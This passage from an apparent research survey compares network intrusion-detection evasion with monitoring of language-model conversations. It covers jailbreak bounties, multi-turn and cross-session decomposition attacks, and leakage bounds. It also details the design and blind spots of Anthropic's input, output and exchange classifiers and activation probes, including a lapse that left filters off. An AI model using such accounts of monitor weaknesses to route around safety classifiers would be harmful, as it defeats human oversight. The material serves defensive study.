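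The device also limits how much memory an attacker can take. Each connection may store up to 25 kilobytes of out-of-order data, and each outside machine may have only one connection with a gap in its data at a time. Legitimate outside machines almost never had two at once, so the second limit rarely affects ordinary users. When the memory is full, the device discards a block at random, so an attacker cannot protect its own data by predicting which block will be discarded.

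If the device has 512 megabytes for out-of-order data, an attacker needs roughly 20,000 machines, at 25 kilobytes each, to fill it. The device then discards data at random, and most of what it discards belongs to the attacker. If legitimate connections are using 30 kilobytes, their data is hit about once in 17,000 tries. Dharmapurikar and Paxson calculated that an attacker would need more than 100,000 machines, each sending 10 megabits per second, to break over 100 legitimate connections per second. These figures come from equations and recorded traffic, not from attacks on a working device.

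An attacker can also fill the connection table by starting connections and never completing them. To free space, Dharmapurikar and Paxson's device reuses the records of incomplete connections first. When memory use shows that it is under attack, Handley and colleagues' normalizer creates a record only after a machine inside the network has sent something on the connection, so unanswered fake connections take up no space. Since the normalizer is in the path of the traffic, it can also fail closed, though an attacker might exploit that to cut off legitimate users.

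### Reassembling only what looks suspicious

Varghese and colleagues questioned whether a detector had to reassemble everything. Their method, Split-Detect, cuts the pattern into pieces and searches each packet for a whole piece. Suppose the pattern is "butterscotch", cut into "butt", "ersc" and "otch". A sender avoiding whole pieces can put at most six consecutive letters of the word in a packet, such as "utters", because any run of seven contains a whole piece.

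In general, with pieces of *p* letters, a packet can contain at most 2*p* − 2 letters of the pattern without containing a whole piece. To stay under that limit, the sender has to use several tiny packets or send data out of order, and both are unusual enough to notice. A fast first stage checks for pieces and for these signs, and passes suspicious connections to a slower second stage that reassembles them completely. Because a match only leads to this second check, short pieces don't cause the false alarms that a search for "can" would.

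Varghese and colleagues simulated the first stage on recorded traffic. On one busy internet link, with 30-letter patterns each split into five pieces, it kept records for about 5% of connections and passed on about 8% of packets. For a million connections, keeping 150-bit records on 5% of them takes 7.5 megabits, which was small enough to fit on a chip. A conventional detector needs at least 128 megabits.

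The savings varied more than these figures suggest. In the recording from the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, the first stage kept records for about 21% of connections. A real system would also pass on more traffic than the simulations did, because they left out the pieces themselves and so didn't count ordinary traffic that happens to contain one.

Split-Detect also depends on receivers, because a sender can overlap large packets so that each adds only one new letter, leaving no tiny packets to detect. Varghese and colleagues therefore assumed that every receiver would change its TCP software to reject overlapping data that didn't match. The method was also limited to patterns of fixed length. It could miss a pattern's first and last pieces, so the second stage had to block anything that contained the middle ones. For "butterscotch", that means blocking "underscore", which contains "ersc".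 Longer patterns make such false matches much less likely, but Varghese and colleagues still expected security analysts to dislike blocking on a partial match.

### Whether the fixes held

Cheng and colleagues tested Snort and two commercial products, FortiGate and ZyXEL, against 20 ways of disguising traffic at the IP and TCP levels. All three caught the attack when it came in IP fragments, a technique that had defeated all four detectors tested in 1998. They also handled wrong checksums, misordered packets and packets that would expire before reaching the receiver. The commercial products had adopted normalization, and Snort tracked each connection so that it could ignore packets the receiver would drop.

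Sufficiently small TCP segments still got the attack past all three. Cheng and colleagues could find out why only for Snort, whose source code is public. They added print statements and found that Snort reassembled the segments, but with the smallest ones it passed only 269 of the 484 bytes to the pattern search. The rule needed four matches, and the last two were in the missing part. An administrator could still set a detector to raise an alarm about a burst of tiny segments, but the alarm wouldn't identify the attack.

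More recently, Aubard and colleagues tested whether detectors handle overlaps in the same way as the machines they protect. Two pieces of data can overlap in nine ways. One may cover the other completely, for example, or they may share only a start or an end. They tried all nine on recent versions of four families of operating system, for a total of 36 cases per protocol, and compared the results with Snort, Suricata and Zeek, as Bro is now called. These are the cases in which the detector and the receiver disagreed:

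| Protocol | Snort | Suricata | Zeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
| IPv6 | 6 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| TCP | 1 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

Snort and Suricata, which allow a separate rule for each receiver, did better than Zeek, which uses one rule for all receivers. The TCP rules from 2007 still work almost perfectly. The IP rules now work less well, partly because Windows and Linux have changed how they treat overlapping fragments since 2005. Snort's remaining IP errors are less dangerous because they let an attacker trigger false alarms but not hide an attack.

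The IPv6 ban on overlapping fragments hasn't solved the problem either. When Aubard and colleagues tested the overlaps one at a time, every operating system still accepted at least six of the nine types.

Real networks may do worse than the table suggests because the tests assumed administrators had assigned every rule correctly. The tests also covered only pairs of overlapping pieces. A follow-up study, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), points out that no earlier work had tested longer sequences exhaustively across a wide range of systems.

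### Encryption and the move to the endpoints

All these methods of searching traffic assume that the detector can read it. When a browser and a website encrypt their connection, a detector on the network can still put the packets in order, but the word "candy" no longer appears in the result. The addresses and port numbers usually stay readable, so a firewall can keep its connection table, and a detector can still record which machines communicate, when, and how much they send. To search the contents, an organization has to inspect them on the machines at either end or install a device that decrypts the traffic along the way.

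Moving detection to the endpoints also solves the reassembly problem. A detector on the receiving machine can read the data after that machine has decrypted and reassembled it, so it doesn't have to predict the result. Handley and colleagues noted this advantage in 2001 but set the approach aside, because a few monitors on the main network links could cover an entire site cheaply, while a detector on every machine would be hard to deploy and manage. Varghese and colleagues added that network administrators often don't control the endpoints and can't count on the software there being up to date.

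A detector on one machine also misses what happens on the others. If an attacker tries one password on each of fifty machines, each detector records a single failed login, and the organization has to collect the records from all fifty to see the attack.

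## What reassembly means in a conversation

A company that runs a language model has the same advantage as a detector on the receiving machine, because it runs both the model and the monitor and can give them the same text. This makes a single conversation easier to monitor than a network stream. The comparison holds less well beyond a single conversation, and extra memory is not enough to fix that.

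### Matching the parts

| Network | Conversation | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Message filter or larger monitor | Closely |
| Stream | Conversation history | Closely, within one conversation |
| Packet | One message or reply | Loosely, because a message makes sense by itself |
| Connection table | Records that link messages to a conversation or an account | Loosely, because the link can be missing |
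| Receiver | The model, or a person who collects its answers | Closely for the model, hardly at all for the person |

Unlike a network stream, a conversation history reaches the model complete and in order, so a monitor with the same copy has no gaps or overlaps to resolve. The monitor and the model can still interpret it differently. If a small classifier misses a joke or reads Welsh badly, it can misidentify what the user wants when the model does not. This is the conversational version of reassembly ambiguity, but an administrator can't fix it as on a network, by assigning a reassembly rule to each operating system.

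Messages resemble packets only loosely. A router splits data without regard to meaning, so a fragment can end in the middle of a word and be useless until it is joined to the rest. The nearest equivalent in a conversation is payload splitting, in which a user sends pieces of a word and has the model join them. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that the model still has to produce the forbidden content, so a filter on replies can catch it. In a decomposed request, by contrast, every question makes sense alone and gets a useful answer.

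The connection table depends on labels that the attacker needs too. If a sender changes the port number on one packet, the receiver won't join it to the others, so the sender has to label the packets correctly for the attack to work. An attacker in a conversation doesn't need to keep the same account name, because an answer is just as useful whichever account it came from.

### Who puts the parts together

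In multi-turn escalation, the model combines the parts of a harmful request spread across the conversation, and a monitor that reads the same conversation has access to the same parts. Pramod and colleagues note that the later turns of these conversations are recognizably harmful.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the conversations that a stateless filter misses but a stateful one could catch. Let *g* be a risk score for each turn by itself, with an alarm at *τ*, and let *G* be a score for each turn given everything before it, with an alarm at *θ*. A conversation belongs to this class if:

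- the conversation as a whole violates the provider's policy,
- *g* stays below *τ* at every turn, and
- *G* reaches *θ* at some turn.

Suppose both alarms go off at 0.5. A harmful conversation qualifies if no turn scores above 0.3 by itself but the score based on the history reaches 0.7 at the sixth turn. The last condition limits the definition to conversations whose history contains enough evidence. The history may not contain enough if the user gets half of the answers somewhere else.

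In decomposition, a person can combine the answers themselves, as in the guessing game, or give them to another model to combine, and in both cases the complete result never passes through the monitor. Network attacks are different because they have to reach the protected machine, so a detector in front of it receives every packet, however the sender arranged them. In a conversation, the useful material goes out to the user, and the people at risk are usually somewhere else.

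The idea is older than language models. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) mentions a version by Isaac Asimov, in which several robots each do something that looks innocent to them, and together they poison a human.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A *linkable group* contains the requests that a provider can connect to each other. An *access coalition* contains the requests whose answers end up with one party. The two can differ because one party can have several accounts and one account can serve several unrelated people.

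Suppose three accounts each ask a question, and the three answers together complete a harmful task. One person may be collecting all the answers, or the accounts may belong to strangers who don't share them. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any monitor that works from them makes the same decisions in both, however much it remembers. Sun and colleagues prove this, and also that calculating more from the same records doesn't help, because summaries, risk scores and even the model's internal activity are the same in both cases.

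The proof applies to identical records. Real accounts that belong to one person may share a payment card or a pattern of timing, which the provider could use to link them. Sun and colleagues suggest looking for such evidence through identity checks, payments and reputation, or restricting what people can do with the answers, for example by limiting the tools available to them. These measures somewhat reduce honest users' access or privacy.

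### Joining by number and joining by meaning

TCP numbers its bytes and has a written rule for joining them, but nobody has a comparable numbering or rule for joining the meanings of messages in a conversation. Where TCP's rule left a gap, researchers could test each operating system and record what it did.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* gives the harmless example of a user who splits a robotics project into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions share hardly any words, and they have no offsets to show their order and no flag to show that more will follow. A search for similar questions would group the battery question with battery questions from other people, most of whom aren't building a robot.

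The same questions could also serve many different projects. A detector that joins "can" and "dy" gets one word, but a monitor that joins the three robotics questions might get a robot, an electric wheelchair or a term of engineering homework. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case of people who submitted fraudulent job applications and used language models at each stage of recruitment. They asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, as honest applicants do. The fraud was in the applicants' identities, and no single request showed any sign of it.

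A missing part also matters less in a conversation than in IP reassembly. If one IP fragment never arrives, the receiver discards the others, but a person who gets three answers out of four keeps the three and may find the fourth in a library. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* reports that partial refusals can leave enough material to be useful, so a monitor can't assume that blocking one part of a harmful request prevents the harm.

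### Three arguments that filtering has limits in principle

In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues treat a filter as a rule that passes any text in a permitted set and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Most of their argument concerns filters that block text based on its meaning, such as instructions for illegal activities, rather than on particular words.

One argument is about computer programs. Models read and write code, and a provider wants to judge that code by what it does. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if some programs have a behavior and others lack it, no procedure can always tell correctly whether an arbitrary program has it. No filter can therefore sort every program correctly into safe and harmful. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite virus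 detection as evidence that the problem is hard anyway. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that makes some mistakes or blocks whatever it can't work out, and all real filters do one or the other.

Another argument applies to replies of limited length, so it doesn't have this problem. It rests on three premises:

1. If someone rewrites a text reversibly, for example by encrypting it, the text still tells the same thing to a reader who can reverse the process. A harmful text therefore remains harmful.
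2. The model can apply whatever reversible rewriting the user asks for.
3. The filter reads only the reply and has no way to determine which rewritings the user can reverse.

Any permitted text can be produced by rewriting a forbidden one in some way. Any innocent-looking reply could therefore be a harmful one in disguise, and a filter that applied the first premise strictly would have to permit everything or nothing.

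The second premise was doubtful in 2023, when models often got such tasks wrong, but it is more plausible for models that can run code. The third is easier to avoid. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result doesn't cover filters that read the user's messages along with the reply, as exchange classifiers do. The conclusion is also only about what is possible, and a reply that looks like a bread recipe is almost always just a bread recipe.

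The argument about decomposition, which Glukhov and colleagues call "mosaic prompts", covers every kind of filter, including word lists:

1. A complex text consists of simpler parts and a structure for joining them.
2. The filter permits the parts. It has to permit some of them, such as single letters, or the model would be useless.
3. The user can ask for each part in a separate conversation, where the filter has neither the other parts nor the structure.
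4. The user knows the structure and knows what to ask for.

The user can then build a forbidden text out of permitted replies. A provider could prevent this by restricting the model to a list of approved answers and checking every combination in advance, but there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five answers from a list of 1,000.

Glukhov and colleagues point out the weakness of the fourth premise themselves. Someone who collects a text from the model one letter at a time has to know the text already, so they learn nothing. Whether a set of harmless parts is dangerous depends on how much it adds to what the user already knew.

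### Measuring what the answers leak

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues treated harm as information that leaks out over many replies, and they measured the total instead of classifying each reply as permitted or forbidden.

Suppose a secret is one of 16 equally likely numbers. It holds 4 bits of information, because four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Each well-chosen question halves the candidates, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so each answer leaks 1 bit. A stateless filter with a limit of 1.5 bits per answer passes all four answers, which together reveal the secret. A stateful monitor with a limit of 1.5 bits for the whole conversation would block the second answer, because it would bring the total to 2 bits.

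The stateless filter could lower its limit. To keep four answers within 1.5 bits in total, it would have to limit each one to 0.375 bits, which would block all four of these answers. If the user can ask 40 questions, the limit falls to 0.0375 bits per answer, and the filter blocks almost everything.

Glukhov and colleagues' own measure is based on the user's confidence in the right answer. If it rises from *p* to *p*′, the leakage is

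*p*′ × log(*p*′/*p*).

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the user has become, and the *p*′ in front gives more weight to users who end up nearly sure. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first leaks about 2.9 bits and the second about 0.03. With the 16 numbers, the leakage is 0.125 bits after one answer, 0.5 after two, 1.5 after three and 4 after all four. The last answer adds more than the other three combined, which fits the intuition that someone with two candidates left is much closer to the secret than someone with eight.

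They also show that if no single answer can leak more than *ε*, whatever the user already believes, then *k* answers leak at most *k* × *ε* plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. That extra term can account for the whole leak, as when someone encodes a yes-or-no secret in two coins. The first coin lands at random. The second shows the same side if the secret is yes and the opposite side if it is no. Either coin alone reveals nothing, so both pass even when *ε* is zero, but together they reveal the secret.

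A filter can meet a per-answer limit by returning the model's answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. If the most revealing answer leaks 1 bit and the limit is 0.25 bits, the filter returns one answer in four. Honest users get the same blanks, so the model becomes a quarter as useful. A user who repeats every blanked question still gets four answers after about sixteen attempts, so the provider also has to count attempts. Glukhov and colleagues prove that some such loss of usefulness is unavoidable when honest users want to learn much the same things that the provider wants to hide.

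Applying this to live conversations would require a list of harmful answers and a good estimate of what each user already believes, and providers have neither. The paper's experiments avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer. Collecting answers to harmless-looking questions leaked more on average than a standard method of breaking a model's refusals, and it triggered the filter less often. The difference in leakage was statistically significant in only three of four comparisons.

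### How much this matters in practice

The proofs concern what a knowledgeable and determined user could do, and many people who try to misuse a model may be neither. They would have to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. The need for this skill protects against some misuse, but less and less, because software can supply some of the skill. The 2023 paper suggested that a user might learn the structure from the model itself. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who also has a weaker model without safeguards, which can't do the harmful task alone but can divide it up and combine the answers. In their tests, using the two models together worked much better than using the weaker one alone.

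Combining answers also takes effort and often fails. To create their test tasks, Sun and colleagues had a model divide up 491 programming tasks, then dropped nearly half because the parts or the assembled program didn't work. They sent each request only once, so a persistent user would probably do better.

The best objection is that an imperfect filter can still be worth having. Someone who has to ask fifty questions instead of one needs more patience and leaves fifty pieces of evidence for an account review. Glukhov and colleagues largely agree in their 2023 paper. They want providers to treat filtering as a security problem, and they note that security engineers routinely use access controls and user monitoring to manage problems they can't solve.

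It is unclear how often people decompose harmful requests. Brown and colleagues call decomposition common in practice and cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. But those reports describe only cases the companies caught, so they can't be used to estimate a rate, and Sun and colleagues note that public data doesn't show who pools answers.

### Databases, where the losses add up

People who publish statistics have a similar problem and a much better answer to it. Suppose a medical database refuses questions about individuals but answers questions about large groups. An analyst asks how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both questions are about large groups, so the database answers them, but the difference between the two counts reveals whether X has the trait, as Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*.

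*Query auditing* is the stateful remedy. The database checks each question against the earlier ones and refuses if the answers together would reveal too much. Dwork points out that this checking can take an infeasible amount of computation, and that a refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose an analyst learns that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Cy is $90,000, and then asks for the highest between Ann and Bob. A lower answer would reveal that Cy earns $90,000, so the database refuses. But if it refuses only in that case, the refusal reveals the same thing. The database can avoid this by deciding whether to refuse before it looks up the answer, but then it has to refuse more often.

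The auditor also can't reliably recognize reworded repeats, because in a sufficiently rich query language, no general procedure can determine whether two differently worded questions are equivalent.

*Differential privacy* avoids these problems by adding random noise to every answer. Let *K* be the program that answers questions, *D* and *D*′ two databases that differ in one person's record, and *S* any set of possible answers. The program is *ε*-differentially private if

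Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

With *ε* at 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely, so an analyst who sees the answer learns little about whether that person is in the database.

Steinke (2022) proves in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that independent analyses with privacy losses *ε*₁, …, *ε*ₖ have a combined loss of at most *ε*₁ + … + *ε*ₖ. The probability ratios multiply, so the exponents add. He also shows that no smaller bound holds in every case, although a smaller one is possible if the designer accepts a tiny chance of failure.

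The rule lets the database's owner set a *privacy budget*. With a budget of 1, the owner can answer ten counting questions at 0.1 each, with a typical error of about 14 people in each answer, or one question at 1, with a typical error of about 1.4. The owner doesn't need to understand the questions, because the rule treats two unrelated questions the same as one question asked twice. According to the US standards agency NIST, large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully.

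Differential privacy adds random noise to answers, which doesn't suit language models well. A count of 1,000 is still useful if it is off by 14, but a computer program with a few random changes probably won't run. Differential privacy also hides each person's record while letting general facts through, and harmful know-how consists of general facts.

Dwork illustrates this with Alan Turing's height. If someone knows that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, a database that gives the average reveals his height, even if he isn't in it. Because people will always learn things from a useful database, differential privacy limits only the extra risk of being in it and doesn't try to prevent disclosures like this one. Glukhov and colleagues' limit on leakage is closer to the more ambitious goal that differential privacy replaced.

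The budget also belongs to the data, so it doesn't matter how many accounts the questions come from. A provider could copy this by giving each dangerous subject a single budget shared by all users, but thousands of students and engineers with ordinary questions would soon use it up. Separate budgets for each account would avoid this, but a person with several accounts would then have several budgets.

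## Classifiers that read each reply in its conversation

Anthropic's earlier filters each used only part of the conversation, although a provider has all of it. One classifier read the user's messages and another read the model's replies. After testers found ways to get past them, the company built a single classifier that reads both.

### Two filters, each with half the text

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the older design. The "constitution" is a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample questions and answers for each category, and other programs translate and rephrase them for variety. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results, along with harmless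 text from contractors. To cover a new threat, the company edits the list and retrains the classifiers.

The output classifier estimated at every token how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and cut the reply off if the estimate crossed a threshold. Users could therefore read a reply while the model was still writing it.

The main target was *universal jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argued that a person without training would need help with many steps and couldn't recognize a wrong answer, so a jailbreak that worked only once or twice would be of little use. They offered 405 people up to $15,000 each to get ten forbidden questions answered. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected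 model gives.

That prototype refused far too many harmless requests. With a later version, the model refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Later testers got past this design because each filter lacked context that the other had. A reply such as "about two hours, with the lid on" could be about soup or about something dangerous, and a filter that checks the reply without the question can't distinguish the two. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the workarounds also made the model's answers worse, some much more than others. They took this as a warning that attackers could probably find workarounds that harm the answers less.

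### One classifier for the whole exchange

The new *exchange classifier* first scores the prompt, as an input filter would, before the model writes anything. During the reply, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens as a continuation of the conversation and updates its score. If the score crosses the threshold, the reply stops, although the user may already have read the beginning.

Rereading the conversation from the start for every batch would take a lot of computation. *Prompt caching* stores the results from processing earlier text, so the classifier processes each token only once.

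The change required little new training. Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of input classifier as before, built on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, but let it read the replies as well. It required about 50% more compute than the old pair of input and output filters, in which the output filter was a smaller model.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both systems by offering rewards, this time with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted if it earned at least half as many points as an unprotected model's. They called an attack a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got more than five of the eight questions answered. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, so that neither could look stronger just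 by refusing more.

Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, less than half as many per query. Four of the 13 got all eight questions answered, and testers said these took 27 hours to find on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answered, and it took 100 hours.

The difference is encouraging, but two vulnerabilities are very few to base a rate on. The older system received about 75% of the combined queries, so if the two systems were equally strong, we would expect it to have about 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities. It had 13, and if each query were an independent try, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in four. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little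 difference.

### A cheap first look

Few conversations have anything to do with weapons, so running a good classifier on all of them wastes most of the compute it uses. A *cascade* avoids this by using a classifier that needs less compute to choose what a better one reads, much as OpenAI's two tiers and the Split-Detect method do. In October 2024 Anthropic sketched a cascade for checks after the fact, in which Claude 3 Haiku would scan the traffic and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would examine whatever looked suspicious.

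In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first stage costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that, or about 77%. The cascade uses less than half as much compute as running the better classifier on everything. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade, because the updated second-stage classifier alone used three times less compute than its predecessor.

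The first stage offers the most room for further savings. By the same calculation, halving the traffic that reaches the second stage would reduce the cost only from 0.43 to 0.38, while a free first stage would reduce it to 0.10.

False alarms in the first stage do little harm because they only trigger a second check. Misses are serious because those exchanges never reach the second stage. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches only about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests.

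Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, a rate almost identical to the exchange classifier's, and none of the five produced answers to all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results are therefore poor evidence about the most capable attackers. The blogger thezvi (2026) takes a similar view in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, where he judges that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods.

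### Reading the model's own activations

To make the first stage almost free, Cunningham and colleagues reused work that the model does anyway. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called *activations*, which depend on that token and on the text before it. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*.

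The *a*'s are the activations. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that a higher *z* means the exchange is more likely to be harmful.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe also gets the context without processing the conversation again, because the model has already processed it.

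Training a probe to work in the middle of a reply is harder because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward scoring that question as 50% likely to be harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged *z* over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't set off an alarm. During training, they also weighted each position in an exchange in proportion to *e*^*z*, using the averaged score. If the averages at three positions are −3, −3 and 3, the last gets about 99.5% of the weight, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. In a harmless conversation, most of the weight falls on the probe's most confident false alarm, which training then corrects. It makes sense to focus on that mistake because a single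 alarm ends the reply.

In use, the probe updates a running average with every token, so it stores only one extra number. Some monitors carry a similar risk score from one turn to the next.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from testers whose work had not gone into the training data, attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time, nearly as rarely as they got past a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting using the same exchanges they tested it on, which inflates the result, but weighting the scores equally did almost as well.

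### The finished system

The final version runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the score is

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

Suppose the alarm goes off when the combined score reaches 0. If the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −4, the combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.7, and the reply continues. A negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score, but only if it is far enough below 0.

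With a first stage that uses almost no compute, average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what the earlier cascade used and less than a fortieth of what the single exchange classifier used. In December 2025, Anthropic trialed the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, alongside the safeguards already in use, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours on it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

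| System | Running cost (older system = 100) | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Together, the tests are better evidence for reading the whole exchange than the first comparison was. The older design received 41% of all the queries but had 13 of the 21 vulnerabilities, or 62%. If all four systems were equally strong, chance would produce a share that high about one time in twenty. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with grading checklists, which should have made those tests harder to withstand. But they also replaced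 four of the eight questions, so the tests aren't strictly comparable.

The fall in computation is much more certain than the gain in strength, which is estimated from a handful of successful attacks. Most of the fall in refusals must have come from something other than reading whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

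The 0.05% includes every false alarm, so the system wrongly flagged at most about one query in 2,000. The figure can't show how many harmful exchanges the system missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

### What the classifier never reads

An exchange classifier reads only the context it receives, so it can't catch a request split across separate conversations. The bounty tests weren't designed to measure this kind of splitting, because they counted only detailed answers to eight forbidden questions.

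The classifier should do better against multi-turn escalation, but Cunningham and colleagues don't give separate results for those attacks. They also cut the stored exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens for the probe experiments. There is therefore little evidence that the method works on very long conversations.

The classifiers also cover only the subjects that Anthropic chooses. The ones in these tests look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a fraudulent job application could pass every stage without being flagged. Each subject needs its own rules, and deciding what they should block can take several attempts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, because the launch version blocked too much harmless work.

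Some traffic doesn't pass through the blocking classifiers. Anthropic exempts certain users after checking that their organizations are legitimate and handle information securely. It also exempted about 50,000 people by mistake for eleven months.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that, by mistake, its biology classifiers had blocked nothing on its outside contractors' platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the classifiers, until April 2026. In that time, the contractors, who give feedback on the models, had about 133 million exchanges with them. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of the vendors'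 checks were too weak to stop even the less sophisticated kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so the safeguard failed open, like a crashed network detector.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biology in every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from safety testing. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had either good or bad purposes.

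Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Another commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated interaction, not a few exchanges. But the figures work out to about 2,700 exchanges per contractor, which is plenty for spreading a task over many short conversations.

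The search of the transcripts is therefore stronger evidence than their length. But if Sonnet 5 judged the messages one at a time, the search could have missed harmful requests split across turns, just as a stateless filter can.

Anthropic concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist. It raised its February 2026 assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" because that assessment had overlooked the contractors' platforms. According to thezvi, if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had found a route the classifiers didn't cover rather than a jailbreak that beat them.

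A small example had already appeared in the earlier tests, when Sharma and colleagues received a report that looked like a universal jailbreak but was caused by a programming error. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the whole system from end to end for this reason. If Anthropic had regularly sent a harmless phrase, one the classifiers were trained to block, through every route to its models, the contractors' platforms would have failed the first test.

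## Risk scores carried from turn to turn

Anthropic's exchange classifier judges a reply by reading the whole conversation that led to it. A monitor can instead carry forward much less, such as a single score for how risky the conversation has been so far. Research teams published monitors of both kinds in 2026, and their test results conflict on whether more history helps.

### Three ways to remember

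Some monitors reread the full history at every turn. Others compress it into a *learned state*, a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network updates after each turn. Training determines what those numbers represent, so a person usually can't interpret them. The rest keep an explicit *running score*, in which a rule written by a person combines the latest turn's risk with the previous score.

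In a conversation of 40 turns with 500 tokens each, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each turn processes 500 + 1,000 + … + 20,000 = 410,000 tokens, while one that reads only the new text processes 20,000.

Prompt caching brings the first figure down to 20,000 as well. The classifier still compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the fortieth turn takes more computation than the first. It also has to store its results for the earlier text between turns. A classifier with the design of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, stores about 131 kilobytes per token.

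| Design | Tokens processed over 40 turns | Kept after the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reread everything | 410,000 | Only the text |
| Reread with a cache | 20,000 | About 2.6 GB |
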